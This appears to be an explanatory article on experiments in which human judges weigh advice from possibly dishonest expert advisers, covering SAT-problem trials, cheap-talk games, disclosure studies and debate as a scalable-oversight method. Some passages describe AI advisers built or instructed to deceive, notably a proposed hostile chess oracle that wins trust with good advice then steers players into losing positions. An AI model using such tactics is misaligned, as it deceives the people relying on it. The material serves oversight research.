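# Experiments with humans judging deceptive expert advice in games and puzzles

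## What do these experiments measure?

In experiments on deceptive expert advice, a person called the judge has to make a choice in a task with a known right answer, after getting advice from an adviser who knows more and may be dishonest. The adviser can be another person or an AI system, such as a chess engine or a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary prose). A dishonest adviser is one that the experimenter has paid, assigned or trained to make the judge choose wrongly. The terms "judge" and "adviser" come from older research on how people use one another's advice, which researchers later extended to advice from AI, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts.

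In a simple trial, a participant acting as a judge has sixty seconds to choose between two possible answers, "a" and "b", to a maths problem from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A right answer earns 50 cents, a wrong one loses 50 cents, and a blank does neither. Beforehand, the experimenter picks two other participants at random to be advisers, shows them the correct answer and lets each report a letter to the room. One adviser earns 50 cents for every judge who gets the problem right, and the other earns 50 cents for every judge who gets it wrong. With eleven judges, the usual number, each adviser stands to gain or lose up to $5.50 on one problem. The judges know that one adviser is on their side and the other is against them, but not which is which.

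Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, designed this trial to imitate a jury hearing rival expert witnesses. To limit stray clues, they seated everyone behind partitions, and when reports were given aloud, the experimenter read both so that nobody could listen for a nervous tone. They used a new pair of advisers for each problem so that nobody could build up a reputation. In the basic version, an adviser gives a letter without reasons and faces no penalty for lying. Economists call such statements cheap talk, meaning that they are free to make and the listener cannot check them.

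Maths problems are useful in these experiments because their correct answers are known. After a real trial, nobody can look up whether the verdict was correct, so nobody can say for certain that a witness misled the jury. With an SAT problem, the experimenter can separately score whether the adviser reported the wrong letter and whether the judge then picked it. Chess allows similar scoring, since engines far stronger than any human can estimate how much a recommended move weakens a player's position, and so do trivia questions and comprehension questions about a story. Boudreau and McCubbins add that judges of maths problems, like jurors, bring prior knowledge to the task. Their participants' SAT maths scores ran from 450 to a perfect 800, so some could check the advice for themselves and others could not. The puzzles have lower stakes than a trial, and fifty cents gives participants little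 reason to deliberate at length.

AI safety researchers took up the design because people may have to rely on systems whose work they cannot fully check. They call this problem scalable oversight, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines it as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. The problem already matters in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training steers the model towards what they rate highly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the result is a model that sounds truthful without necessarily being so. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed studying the human side of the problem right away, with people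 standing in for the AI advisers because the language models of the time could not sustain a real argument. The chess games in which a weak player gets advice from stronger players, some of whom lie, grew out of the same worry, as LordWilmgaddark explained in *Deception chess* when recruiting players.

The puzzle must have a plausible false answer, or the honest adviser will win just because the other answer is obviously wrong. The advisers must know more than the judge, but not have enough space to give a complete proof. The judge must also be able to check something. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a coin toss that only the two advisers have seen, where no argument can help the judge learn the result. Finally, the liar should have no human "tells" that an AI would lack. Inventing a lie takes time, so Michael and colleagues held back each adviser's message until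 both had been submitted.

### Skill gaps and information gaps

An adviser can know more than the judge for two different reasons. One is an information gap, which the experimenter creates in the SAT trial by showing the advisers the answer. Michael and colleagues created one using science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. The advisers could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short excerpts they chose to quote, up to 250 characters per turn in a debate. Software marked genuine quotations, so the judge could trust that the wording was accurate, but not that the selection was fair. Because the stories were fiction, the judge was unlikely to know the answer from elsewhere.

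A skill gap is a difference in ability at the task itself. A beginner and a grandmaster can both see the whole chessboard, but the beginner understands less of the position. Carro and colleagues worked with a gap of this sort. Their adviser was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, and their judges were people without expertise in the field. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. The model's advantages were its greater knowledge and its ability to argue. It had no secret text or answer key.

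An experiment can show different things depending on whether the judge lacks a text or lacks skill. Hiding a text leaves the judge's ability to reason intact, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, and the experimenter knows exactly what the judge is missing. One well-chosen quotation may close that gap, but it can't close the gap between a beginner and a grandmaster. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expect the gap between people and superhuman AI to include mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so hiding a story reproduces only part of it. An honest adviser who has seen the answer key should never recommend a wrong answer, but one who is merely better at chess will sometimes blunder, and the judge then has to tell blunders from lies.

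### Consultancy, debate and the other choices

In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask questions. Michael and colleagues had the adviser argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant this as a worst case, since a real system might be right far more often. Kenton and colleagues also describe an open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it considers correct. Someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's reply is in much the same position as the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison explicitly.

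In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers before the same judge. Researchers hope that each will expose the other's false claims, and several of the studies compare debate directly with advice from a single consultant. To keep the comparison fair, Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge had the same amount of text available per round in both formats.

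Researchers also choose who gives the advice. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paired people taking a ten-question quiz with either a human or a language model over live chat. For each question, the adviser received a secret instruction to steer the judge towards either the right answer or the wrong one, so the same adviser could be honest on question three and dishonest on question four. The human advisers earned money when the judge gave the answer they had been pushing. A language model has no use for money, so its motive comes from its instructions. In the story experiment, nobody's pay depended on winning, and the advisers competed for places on a leaderboard.

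What judges are told about the adviser beforehand probably matters as much as any of this. Boudreau and McCubbins told their judges that exactly one of the two advisers had opposed interests. Liu and colleagues said only that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. This is closer to how most users think of a chatbot, and it invites people to defer to the AI. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed giving the player the precise odds that the adviser was hostile. Judges can therefore be suspicious of a false recommendation in one experiment and trust the same recommendation in another, and this alone may explain a difference in results.

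The experiments also differ in whether judges can question the advisers and whether they learn the correct answer. In the story experiment, the judge could question the advisers and decided when to stop. Carro and colleagues had their judges read a finished debate, and judges in the SAT trial got two letters. Michael and colleagues revealed the correct answer after every session so that judges could learn from their mistakes. Without feedback, a judge can be lied to repeatedly and never find out.

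### Four measures

Decision accuracy is the share of tasks on which the judge ends with the right answer. Measuring it requires deciding how to score blanks. Boudreau and McCubbins scored a blank as zero, the same as a wrong answer. But a blank left judges 50 cents better off than a wrong answer, so the researchers also reported earnings. A judge who abstains when in doubt looks better on earnings than on accuracy.

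A judge's following rate is the share of recommendations the judge adopts. It is of little use unless it is calculated separately for true and false recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls taking bad advice over-reliance and refusing good advice under-reliance. It distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system but still follow it because they have nothing better.

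Agreement with the adviser is not yet following. Suppose a player would have found the best move in 70 positions out of 100 and an honest adviser recommends the best move every time. The two agree on at least 70 moves even if the player never reads the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) accordingly treats reliance as unknowable wherever the first choice and the advice coincide. Miller and colleagues proposed a neat remedy: the player commits to a move before seeing any advice, and may afterwards only keep that move or take one that the adviser suggested. The experimenter can then work out what *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction:

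switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ decisions on which judge and adviser first disagreed

If the player in the example adopts 15 of the 30 recommended moves that differed from their own, agreement is 85%, but the switch fraction, which measures the influence of the advice, is 50%.

The detection rate is how often the judge correctly identifies which adviser, or which statement, is dishonest. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two advisers and less often with three of whom one is honest, so readers need to know how many options the judge had to interpret a detection rate.

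Calibration is how well a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A perfectly calibrated judge who claims to be 80% sure is right on 80% of such occasions. Michael and colleagues measured calibration by sorting judgements into ten-point bands of confidence and comparing the confidence in each band with the share of correct answers. They scored each session as log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally put on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the time penalty, a judge lost 0.15 points for assigning the correct answer a probability of 90%, 1 point for 50%, and 3.3 points for 10%. This kind of rule encourages candour because judges get the best average score by stating exactly what they believe.

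These measures can differ because a judge can make fairly accurate decisions without recognizing which adviser is dishonest. Suppose a judge solves 100 problems, 50 with an honest adviser and 50 with a dishonest one. Both advisers are more skilled than the judge but fallible, and the dishonest one mixes some sound advice with the bad. The judge gets 45 problems (90%) right with the honest adviser and 30 (60%) with the dishonest one, so overall decision accuracy is 75%. After each problem, the experimenter asks whether the adviser was honest. The judge attributes every bad tip to an ordinary mistake and says yes all 100 times. Those answers are right 50 times, the accuracy expected from guessing.

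The 75% also depends partly on the share of dishonest advisers the experimenter chose. If only one adviser in ten had been dishonest, the same judge would have scored 87%. The separate scores, 90% with honest advisers and 60% with dishonest ones, are more informative than the pooled score.

In some designs, a consistent judge's decision accuracy and detection rate must be the same. Suppose a consultancy has two possible answers, and the judge knows that an honest adviser always defends the right one and a dishonest adviser always defends the wrong one. Choosing an answer then also means deciding whether the adviser is honest. The two measures can differ when liars can tell the truth for a while or honest advisers can make mistakes.

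### Judges working alone

None of these figures shows whether the advice helped. If the invented judge would have solved 65 problems alone, hearing the advisers raised the score by ten, despite the lies. If the judge would have solved 80 alone, it lowered the score by five. For this reason, Boudreau and McCubbins had a control group work through the problems without advisers, and Liu and colleagues had a fifth of their quiz takers do the quiz alone. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. They also chose questions so that about half the judges would start with the wrong general belief, which made it possible to see people talked out of the truth as well as into it.

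Recchia and colleagues argue that judges should also be compared with one who always follows the adviser. When the experimenter assigns the adviser the wrong answer half the time, that judge would score 50%, and almost any ability to tell good advice from bad would beat it. In their first study, the model was known to be right on 75% of the questions, so the invented judge's 75% would only have matched the score of someone who always followed the advice.

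## Should a person listen to an adviser who may be lying, and do people?

A judge with two possible answers can follow a recommendation, do the opposite or ignore it. Let q be the probability that the judge finds the right answer alone. It is at least one half, since tossing a coin does that well. Let p be the probability that the adviser is honest. If the adviser knows the answer, and a dishonest adviser always names the wrong one, then following succeeds with probability p, doing the opposite with probability 1 − p, and ignoring the advice with probability q. The judge should therefore

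- follow if p is greater than q,
- do the opposite if 1 − p is greater than q,
- ignore the advice otherwise.

For a judge who is right 70% of the time alone, advice is worth following if the adviser is more than 70% likely to be honest, and worth reversing if the adviser is less than 30% likely to be. In between, no use of the advice raises accuracy, because the judge's own answer is more likely to be right even when the adviser names the other one. The advice should still change the judge's confidence. If the adviser is 60% likely to be honest, the judge should be 78% sure after hearing agreement and 61% sure after hearing disagreement.

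A dishonest adviser who thinks ahead will not lie every time. If only one adviser in ten is honest and the rest always lie, the judge can reverse every recommendation and be right 90% of the time, which is 20 points better than working alone. If dishonest advisers instead lie on a share ℓ of the problems, a recommendation is false with probability (1 − p)ℓ, where p is the share of honest advisers. Reversing it helps only if that probability exceeds q, the judge's accuracy when working alone. In this example, dishonest advisers can lie on at most 78% of problems (0.7 ÷ 0.9) before reversing their advice helps. If they lie at that rate, the judge can do no better than ignore the advice and be right 70% of the time.

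A judge can always ignore the advice, so lies can push average accuracy below q, the judge's accuracy without advice, only if the judge is wrong about how often the advice is true. Judges who do worse with an adviser than without one have usually trusted the adviser too much.

### When a probable liar is worth following

An adviser who is probably hostile can still be worth following when there are more than two options. Miller and colleagues imagine a judge who must open one of N doors, one of which hides a prize. The adviser knows which door it is, and the judge has no idea. A blind guess wins with probability 1/N and following the adviser wins with probability p, so the judge should follow whenever p exceeds 1/N. With 100 doors and an adviser who is 95% likely to be lying, following wins 5% of the time and guessing wins 1%. Avoiding the named door is no better than guessing, because a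 lie rules out only one of the 100 doors.

This argument holds only if the wrong doors are equally bad and the judge knows nothing. A chess player in a nearly lost position similarly has little to lose by trying a suspicious move. Miller and colleagues considered such cases useless for research because the player follows the advice without exercising judgement. They suggested tracking the player's estimate of the chance of winning so that the experimenter could separate these cases from the others.

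They also used doors to study when an honest adviser can prove its honesty. In this version, the judge opens two doors in turn and receives a recommendation before each. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small one, and the rest hide nothing. An honest adviser points to the great prize in the first round. A dishonest one never would, because it would lose more by giving away that prize than it could gain in the second round. A judge who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second recommendation. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, meaning that the two types of adviser behave differently enough to tell apart.

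Suppose there is also a trap that goes off only if the judge opens its door second, and that it does much more harm than the great prize does good. A dishonest adviser will then give up the prize in the first round to be believed in the second. Good early advice therefore no longer shows that the adviser is honest, however valuable it was.

### What cheap talk can convey

So far the adviser's interests have either fully matched the judge's or fully opposed them. Many real advisers are in between, like a salesperson who wants a satisfied customer but also a slightly larger sale. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such an adviser can convey when lying itself carries no penalty. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) turned their model into a game simple enough for a laboratory.

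A computer picks 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random and shows the number only to the adviser, who sends the judge a message about it. The judge then chooses a whole number from 1 to 9. The judge's ideal choice is the secret number itself. The adviser's ideal choice is higher by an amount d, which both players know. Each player's score is

110 − 10 × (distance between the choice and that player's ideal)^1.4

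When d is 0.5, the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating, so the judge can believe every message. When d is 2, the judge can no longer believe exact numbers, because the adviser would inflate them. A vaguer code can still work, in which the adviser says only "it is 1" or "it is more than 1". The judge answers the first message with 1 and the second with 6, the average of 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the secret number is 1, the adviser wants the judge to choose 3, which is closer to 1 than to 6, so the adviser does best by telling the truth. The same is true if the secret number is 3, because the adviser then wants 5, which is closer to 6. When d is 4, even this code no longer works, and the judge should choose 5 whatever the adviser says. Economists call such messages babbling.

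Crawford and Sobel's general result is that an adviser can convey less information to a judge as their interests move apart. In the limiting case, where their interests in a coin toss are completely opposed, the adviser's reports must carry no information about the toss, because the judge could use any pattern in the lies.

In their 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*, Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when a person should be persuaded by a stranger. Their judge chooses between two options and is unsure which is better, whether the adviser knows, and whether the adviser shares the judge's interests. Lupia (2004), *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*, a set of slides describing the model, gives two minimum conditions for persuasion. The judge must think it more likely than not that their interests agree, and must see some chance that the adviser knows the answer. A judge with a firm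 prior opinion needs more than the minimum. If the adviser certainly knows the answer and both possible mistakes are equally bad, the requirement reduces to the rule for two answers, that p must exceed q.

In this model, outside forces can replace shared interests as a basis for persuasion. The adviser may face a penalty for lying, risk having the statement checked, or have to give something up to speak. But persuasion depends only on what the judge believes about the adviser, so a judge who wrongly believes they share interests will be persuaded just as readily and will be misled.

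### The chess-oracle proposal

In 2020, Miller and colleagues proposed building advisers of this kind for chess. They called them oracles, the usual term for AI systems that can act on the world only by exchanging messages. At the start of a game, the player would be randomly assigned an oracle trained either to help them win or to make them lose. The player would know the odds but not which oracle they had. A hostile oracle would be likely enough that always ignoring the advice would work better than always taking it, so the player could gain only by choosing which advice to follow.

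The training would follow the method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The four programs would be a player, an opponent and the two oracles, which would have more computing power. Before each move, the oracle could send one suggestion, several, or suggestions with reasons, depending on the version. The opponent would train separately, without taking the oracles into account, because Miller and colleagues reasoned that people would first ask a powerful AI about the natural world, which does not adjust to the advice they receive. After millions of games between programs, humans could take over as the player.

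A hostile oracle has to steer the game towards positions in which a natural-looking move turns out badly a few turns later, because the player would notice terrible recommendations and stop listening. Which moves look natural depends on the habits of human players rather than the rules of chess, so the oracle would have to learn some human psychology. If the opponent misses the chance to punish the bad move, the player may spot the flaw afterwards and realise that the oracle is hostile. Good advice given to win trust may also put the player in a position strong enough to win without further help.

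Even the honest oracle may have its best advice rejected. Perfect play in chess endgames often looks bizarre to people, as computer databases of solved positions show, so a player who suspects the oracle may well reject the best move. The honest oracle may therefore have to suggest weaker moves that the player can appreciate. It can't solve this by reassuring the player, because a hostile oracle could say the same things.

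Miller and colleagues said in advance that the worst result would be that players should always ignore an oracle that might be hostile. If players should sometimes listen, they proposed looking at the chance of honesty below which a well-trained player stops listening. A threshold of 40% would be worse than one of 20%, because people would need more assurance before a superior adviser was of any use to them. If the best strategy were to follow only advice one can understand, that would be a reason to prioritize comprehensibility in dealing with powerful AI. They also warned that developers who learned to outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly think they could handle a much more general system.

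No one had built the oracles when Miller and colleagues presented the idea again at a workshop in 2021, and they still hoped someone else would do it. Most of what researchers know about a judge and a single adviser with a stake in the decision comes from economics and political science laboratories, where people played both roles.

### Coin tosses with a paid adviser

Lupia and McCubbins tested their model with coin tosses that the judge could not see. An adviser reported heads or tails, and the judge earned a dollar for each correct prediction. In some trials, a hidden die roll decided whether the adviser profited from the judge's success or failure, and whether the adviser knew how the coin had landed.

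Boudreau, McCubbins and Coulson (2008), in *Knowing when to trust others*, repeated the game with 47 people at the University of California, Davis. Judges earned 50 cents for each correct prediction and made 20 predictions under each of three arrangements. When the adviser also earned 50 cents for each correct prediction, judges followed 92% of reports. When the adviser earned 50 cents for each wrong prediction, judges followed 58%. In the third arrangement, the adviser still profited from wrong predictions but lost a dollar for each false report, so lying could only lose the adviser money. Judges followed 93% of those reports.

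Someone who ignored the reports would match them half the time, so judges facing an opponent came close to the theory but were slightly too trusting. In a second run with 12 people in San Diego, who made 50 predictions under each arrangement, the corresponding rates were 97%, 39% and 96%. Some judges in the 39% case may have been doing the opposite of what they heard, although with so few people the result could easily be chance. A computer issued the reports, which were modelled on the 1998 results. When the researchers questioned the participants afterwards, none doubted that a person had sent them.

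Before each set of tosses in this game, the experimenters explained exactly how the adviser earned money, then quizzed the judges on it and paid them 25 cents per right answer, which made it easier for judges to be suspicious. Boudreau (2007), in *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, examined what happens when the adviser's incentives are less clear. Her experiments, with 450 undergraduates in all, used maths problems instead of coin tosses. A single adviser's statements improved decisions when the adviser's incentives were clear, for instance because the adviser faced a $15 penalty for lying or was certain to be checked. The benefit was unreliable when the penalty was smaller or a check was less likely.

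People may also choose not to listen when advice has a cost. Boudreau and McCubbins cite an experiment by McCubbins and Rodriguez in which 97% of participants chose to receive information from others when it was free, half did at a small cost, and 4% did at a larger one.

### When the judge does not know the stakes

In Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment, described in *Deception* by Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), the adviser saw how much money two options, A and B, would pay each player. The adviser then told the judge, truthfully or not, which option would pay the judge more. The judge chose without knowing the amounts or whether the two players' interests conflicted. The adviser always earned more if the judge took the option that paid the judge less. Gneezy varied how much the adviser stood to gain and the judge to lose.

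| Adviser's gain if the judge takes the worse option | Judge's loss | Advisers who lied | Chose the worse option for the other player when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

The last column comes from a separate game in which the first player picked an option and the second had no say. Many people who would take the money at another's expense were unwilling to lie for it. People also lied less when the harm to the other player was large and more when their own gain was large. Battigalli and colleagues attribute this pattern to guilt, which in their model increases the further the other person's payment falls below what that person expected. Their model would also explain why poker players lie without remorse, since nobody at the table expects the truth.

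Judges followed about 80% of the messages, which is roughly what advisers predicted. The messages were true 64%, 83% and 48% of the time in the three versions, while a judge without other information had a 50% chance of choosing well. Following the advice was therefore better than guessing in the first two versions and only slightly worse in the third. Judges did this well because advisers lied far less than their financial interest alone would suggest.

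### Judges who know the adviser exaggerates

In Cai and Wang's number game, judges knew exactly how far the adviser's interests differed from theirs. The main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. No two people played together more than once, and after every round both players saw the secret number and what each had earned.

As Crawford and Sobel's result implies, messages became less informative as d grew, and judges relied on them less. But both sides still communicated more than the theory predicts. At d = 4, the correlation between the secret number and the message was 0.39 over 580 rounds, and the correlation between the message and the judge's choice was 0.54, when both should have been zero. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that Taiwanese participants were also more honest than the theory predicts.

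Judges did worse by listening to advisers. At d = 4 they averaged 65.84 points, about 8% less than the 71.59 they could expect from choosing 5 every time. Advisers gained, averaging 36.89 points against a predicted 29.46. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* points out that in equilibrium advisers cannot shift the judges' average choice. Its reanalysis of Cai and Wang's data found departures from this prediction in every version of the experiment.

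Ignoring the adviser would still not have been the best strategy, because the messages contained information about the secret number. The judges' mistake was to correct the messages by the wrong amount. When advisers at d = 4 said "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and higher than 5 in 11%. Under the game's scoring formula, a judge who took this message literally would have averaged about 70 points. A judge who answered 3 would have averaged about 80, well above the score for ignoring the adviser.

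Judges erred in both directions. Some believed every message, and others subtracted 4 from every message, which is right if the adviser always overstates by 4 but badly wrong if the adviser tells the truth. Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of their participants into types like these. They found no trend towards the theoretical prediction in a session of 31 rounds, all at d = 4, so practice did not clearly help. The trust also did not seem to be simple deference to someone better informed, because behaviour hardly changed when Cai and Wang gave advisers only a noisy indication of the number.

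### Does disclosing the conflict help?

If people trust advisers too much because they don't know about the advisers' interests, disclosing those interests should help. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find disclosure in virtually every policy meant to limit the harm from conflicts of interest, in fields from accounting to finance.

In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, judges guessed the value of the coins in a jar after hearing an adviser's estimate. Judges earned more the closer they came, as *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes, while an adviser with a conflict of interest earned more if the judge guessed high. Judges who knew about the conflict still discounted the advice too little, and advisers exaggerated more when the conflict was disclosed. Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the greater exaggeration.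 An adviser who expects the judge to discount the estimate has a strategic motive to raise it, and one who has disclosed the conflict may feel morally free to exaggerate more.

In an invented example of how the two effects combine, a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24 and the judge takes off $1, guessing $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the judge takes off $4, guessing $24. Disclosure makes the judge discount the advice four times as much, but the guess is now $4 too high instead of $3.

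Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) followed this finding with further studies of strategic exaggeration and moral licence in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. But *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* reports an experiment in which disclosure made no significant difference to how often advisers deceived or judges mistrusted them. There was no sign of moral licence, and advisers did not expect judges to react much to the disclosure. This does not prove that disclosure has no effect, but it suggests that the perverse result depends on the circumstances.

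Evidence from outside the laboratory is just as mixed, though it is more about how doctors and drug companies behave than how patients do. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research showing that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several common types of drug. A federal disclosure law, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act of 2010, had little effect on average payments to prescribers, and companies ended up paying more money to fewer doctors.

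Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, suggest that experiments disagree because disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In the coin-toss game, for example, judges knew that the adviser profited only from their mistakes, and they mostly stopped listening. A coin-jar adviser is only biased in one direction, so the judge has to estimate by how much. Cai and Wang's participants found that hard even when the screen showed the size of the conflict.

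People therefore seem to discount advice roughly enough when they know the adviser is an outright opponent, but too little when the adviser's interests only partly conflict with theirs. In Cai and Wang's game, judges lost only a modest amount by trusting too much, because many advisers told more of the truth than they needed to. Judges who were equally trusting would lose more to less honest advisers.

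## Do two experts with opposed interests help a person solve a problem?

A judge with only one adviser has nothing to compare the advice with. Courts and election campaigns add a second adviser who wants the opposite outcome, in the hope that each will reveal what the other hides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) worked out when this hope is justified for advisers who can prove what they say and can withhold facts but not invent them.

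Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated, well-informed judge may not need competing advisers. For an unsophisticated judge, competition is not enough in general, but sufficiently opposed interests reduce how much the judge has to know or work out. Suppose a car has a new engine and a cracked frame, and the seller mentions only the engine. A shrewd buyer who knows that frames crack will notice the omission and suspect the worst, but a naive buyer won't. If a rival dealer knows the same facts and profits when the sale falls through, the rival will bring up the frame, and even the naive buyer will learn about both.

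Each of the two advisers in the SAT trial just reports a letter and can't prove it is correct. The judges don't know which adviser profits from wrong answers, so if they hear "a" and "b", either could be the lie. Boudreau and McCubbins therefore predicted that judges would ignore the letters and do no better than a control group working alone. They tested this prediction, along with eleven variations on the basic trial, on 324 students at a large public university.

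### Two letters and no reasons

Judges given only two letters were 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 28 points, so the benefit could be substantial or nil. Judges also earned about 6 cents more per problem, a difference that was not statistically significant. Boudreau and McCubbins present this result in their abstract as evidence that competition improves decisions, but they write in their results section that competition by itself tends not to help.

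Both descriptions have some basis, because nearly all of the benefit came from problems on which both advisers told the truth. Judges were 37 percentage points more likely to be right on those problems, after adjusting for difficulty. On the others, they earned about as much as people working alone. Boudreau and McCubbins infer that judges followed a rule of thumb of believing the advisers when their two letters matched.

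In theory, the rule of trusting matching letters should be useless. If every judge followed it, a dishonest adviser would never match the honest one, since a match would give the answer away. The advisers would then disagree on every problem, and the judges could never apply the rule. If judges ignored the letters, neither adviser would have a reason to prefer one letter to the other, and matching letters would be as likely to be false as true.

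Dishonest advisers sometimes told the truth even though lying carried no penalty, much as advisers in Gneezy's experiment passed up profitable lies. Honest advisers hardly ever named the wrong letter. Both advisers named a wrong letter at the same time only twice, so when they named the same letter, it was almost always correct. Boudreau and McCubbins could not say why judges expected matching answers to be correct, but they suspected that people brought the assumption from everyday life.

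A small calculation shows how easily the rule could fail. Let h be the probability that the honest adviser names the right letter and t the probability that the dishonest one does. If the two choose independently and the judge has no idea of the answer, matching letters are right with probability

ht ÷ [ht + (1 − h)(1 − t)]

A match is more likely to be right than wrong only if h + t is greater than 1. An honest adviser who has seen the answer key has an h close to 1. With h at 98% and t at 20%, a match is right 92% of the time. If the honest adviser instead has to solve the problem and succeeds 85% of the time, a match is right only 59% of the time. If the dishonest adviser also tells the truth on only 10% of problems, the figure falls to 39%, and the judge should pick the letter that neither adviser named.

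The rule would also fail if both advisers profited from the judge's mistakes, since they could agree on the same wrong letter. The opposed payments in the SAT trial ruled this out. The advisers also changed after each problem, so a dishonest one had little chance to learn that judges trusted matching answers and to stop giving them.

### Fines and checks

Witnesses in court risk a perjury charge and cross-examination. To imitate the perjury charge, Boudreau and McCubbins fined either adviser $15, $5 or $1 for naming the wrong letter. To imitate cross-examination, they checked the advisers' letters before passing them on and silently replaced any wrong letter with the right one. They checked either every time or only when a die landed on 1, 2 or 3. In some versions, an adviser caught this way also paid $1 or $2.

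The table gives their estimates in percentage points. "Interval includes zero" marks changes that could be due to chance.

| Arrangement | Change in advisers' truth-telling, compared with letters alone | Change in judges' chance of a right answer, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Letters alone | – | +14 (interval includes zero) |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
| $5 fine | +45 | +50 |
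| $1 fine | +41 | +51 |
| Certain check | +22 (interval includes zero) | +54 |
| Certain check and $1 fine | +46 | +58 |
| Certain check and $2 fine | every adviser told the truth | +60 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (interval includes zero) | +23 |
| 50% chance of a check and $1 fine | +41 | +46 |
| 50% chance of a check and $2 fine | +35 | +40 |
| Exchange of reasons, free | −11 (interval includes zero) | +44 |
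| Exchange of reasons, $1 a time | −5 (interval includes zero) | +43 |

The payoffs explain the effect of the largest fine. A dishonest adviser who turns a right answer into a wrong one gains 50 cents instead of losing 50, a difference of $1 per judge. With eleven judges, a lie can earn at most $11 more than the truth, so a $15 fine always makes the truth more profitable. The judges knew about the fine and could work this out too.

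By the same arithmetic, an adviser fined $1 for lying still profits if the lie misleads more than one judge. Yet the $1 fine made advisers nearly as truthful as the $15 fine, and the difference was not statistically significant. Boudreau and McCubbins point out that few judges would fall for a lie about an easy problem, so a dishonest adviser might not think the lie worth even a $1 fine. This can't fully explain the result, because a lie about a hard problem could easily mislead several judges. Perhaps many advisers were already uncomfortable about lying, so a small fine was enough to deter them.

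The smaller differences in the table are not worth explaining, because the estimates of truth-telling rest on 492 statements across eleven arrangements, about 45 each. For example, when Boudreau and McCubbins added a fine to the 50% check, a $2 fine seemed to work slightly less well than a $1 fine, which is hard to believe.

Checks without fines had little effect on the advisers, because a dishonest adviser lost nothing when the experimenter intercepted a lie. When a check was certain, judges still benefited because every letter they received was true. They still got some problems wrong, so some errors in these experiments had nothing to do with deception. Participants who had ignored guaranteed advice told the researchers afterwards that they had been bored, had made a mistake or had wanted to see what would happen. In a similar experiment by Boudreau with a single adviser, judges who received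 guaranteed advice answered only 83% of the problems correctly. Lupia and McCubbins once paid people for predicting heads regardless of how the coin landed, and the participants predicted heads only 86% of the time.

The 50% check without a fine raised accuracy by 23 points but left earnings almost unchanged. Since a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, judges must have added about as many wrong answers as right ones, mostly on problems they would otherwise have left blank. A check corrected both letters at once, so two different letters showed that no check had taken place and that one adviser was lying. Judges could have done better by trusting matching letters and otherwise relying on their own work or leaving a blank. A judge who did this, and who could solve half the problems without advice, would have been right on about 75% of them even if the dishonest adviser always lied.

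Every fine and check in the experiment depended on someone having the answer key. A court can prosecute a lying witness only if other evidence reveals the truth, and for many questions people ask experts, such evidence never appears.

### Reasons from a liar

In another version, the advisers could argue. Each had three chances to give a reason and reply to the other's, but neither could change the letter it had chosen. They could write their own reasons or choose from a short list of correct and incorrect ones that the experimenters supplied. Judges, who could not ask questions, then read a transcript and had the usual sixty seconds to answer.

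Arguing did not make either adviser more truthful. The dishonest one lied on every problem and the honest one never did, so judges always saw two different letters and the matching rule was useless. Judges were still 43 or 44 percentage points more likely to be right than people working alone, and did significantly better than judges who received only letters.

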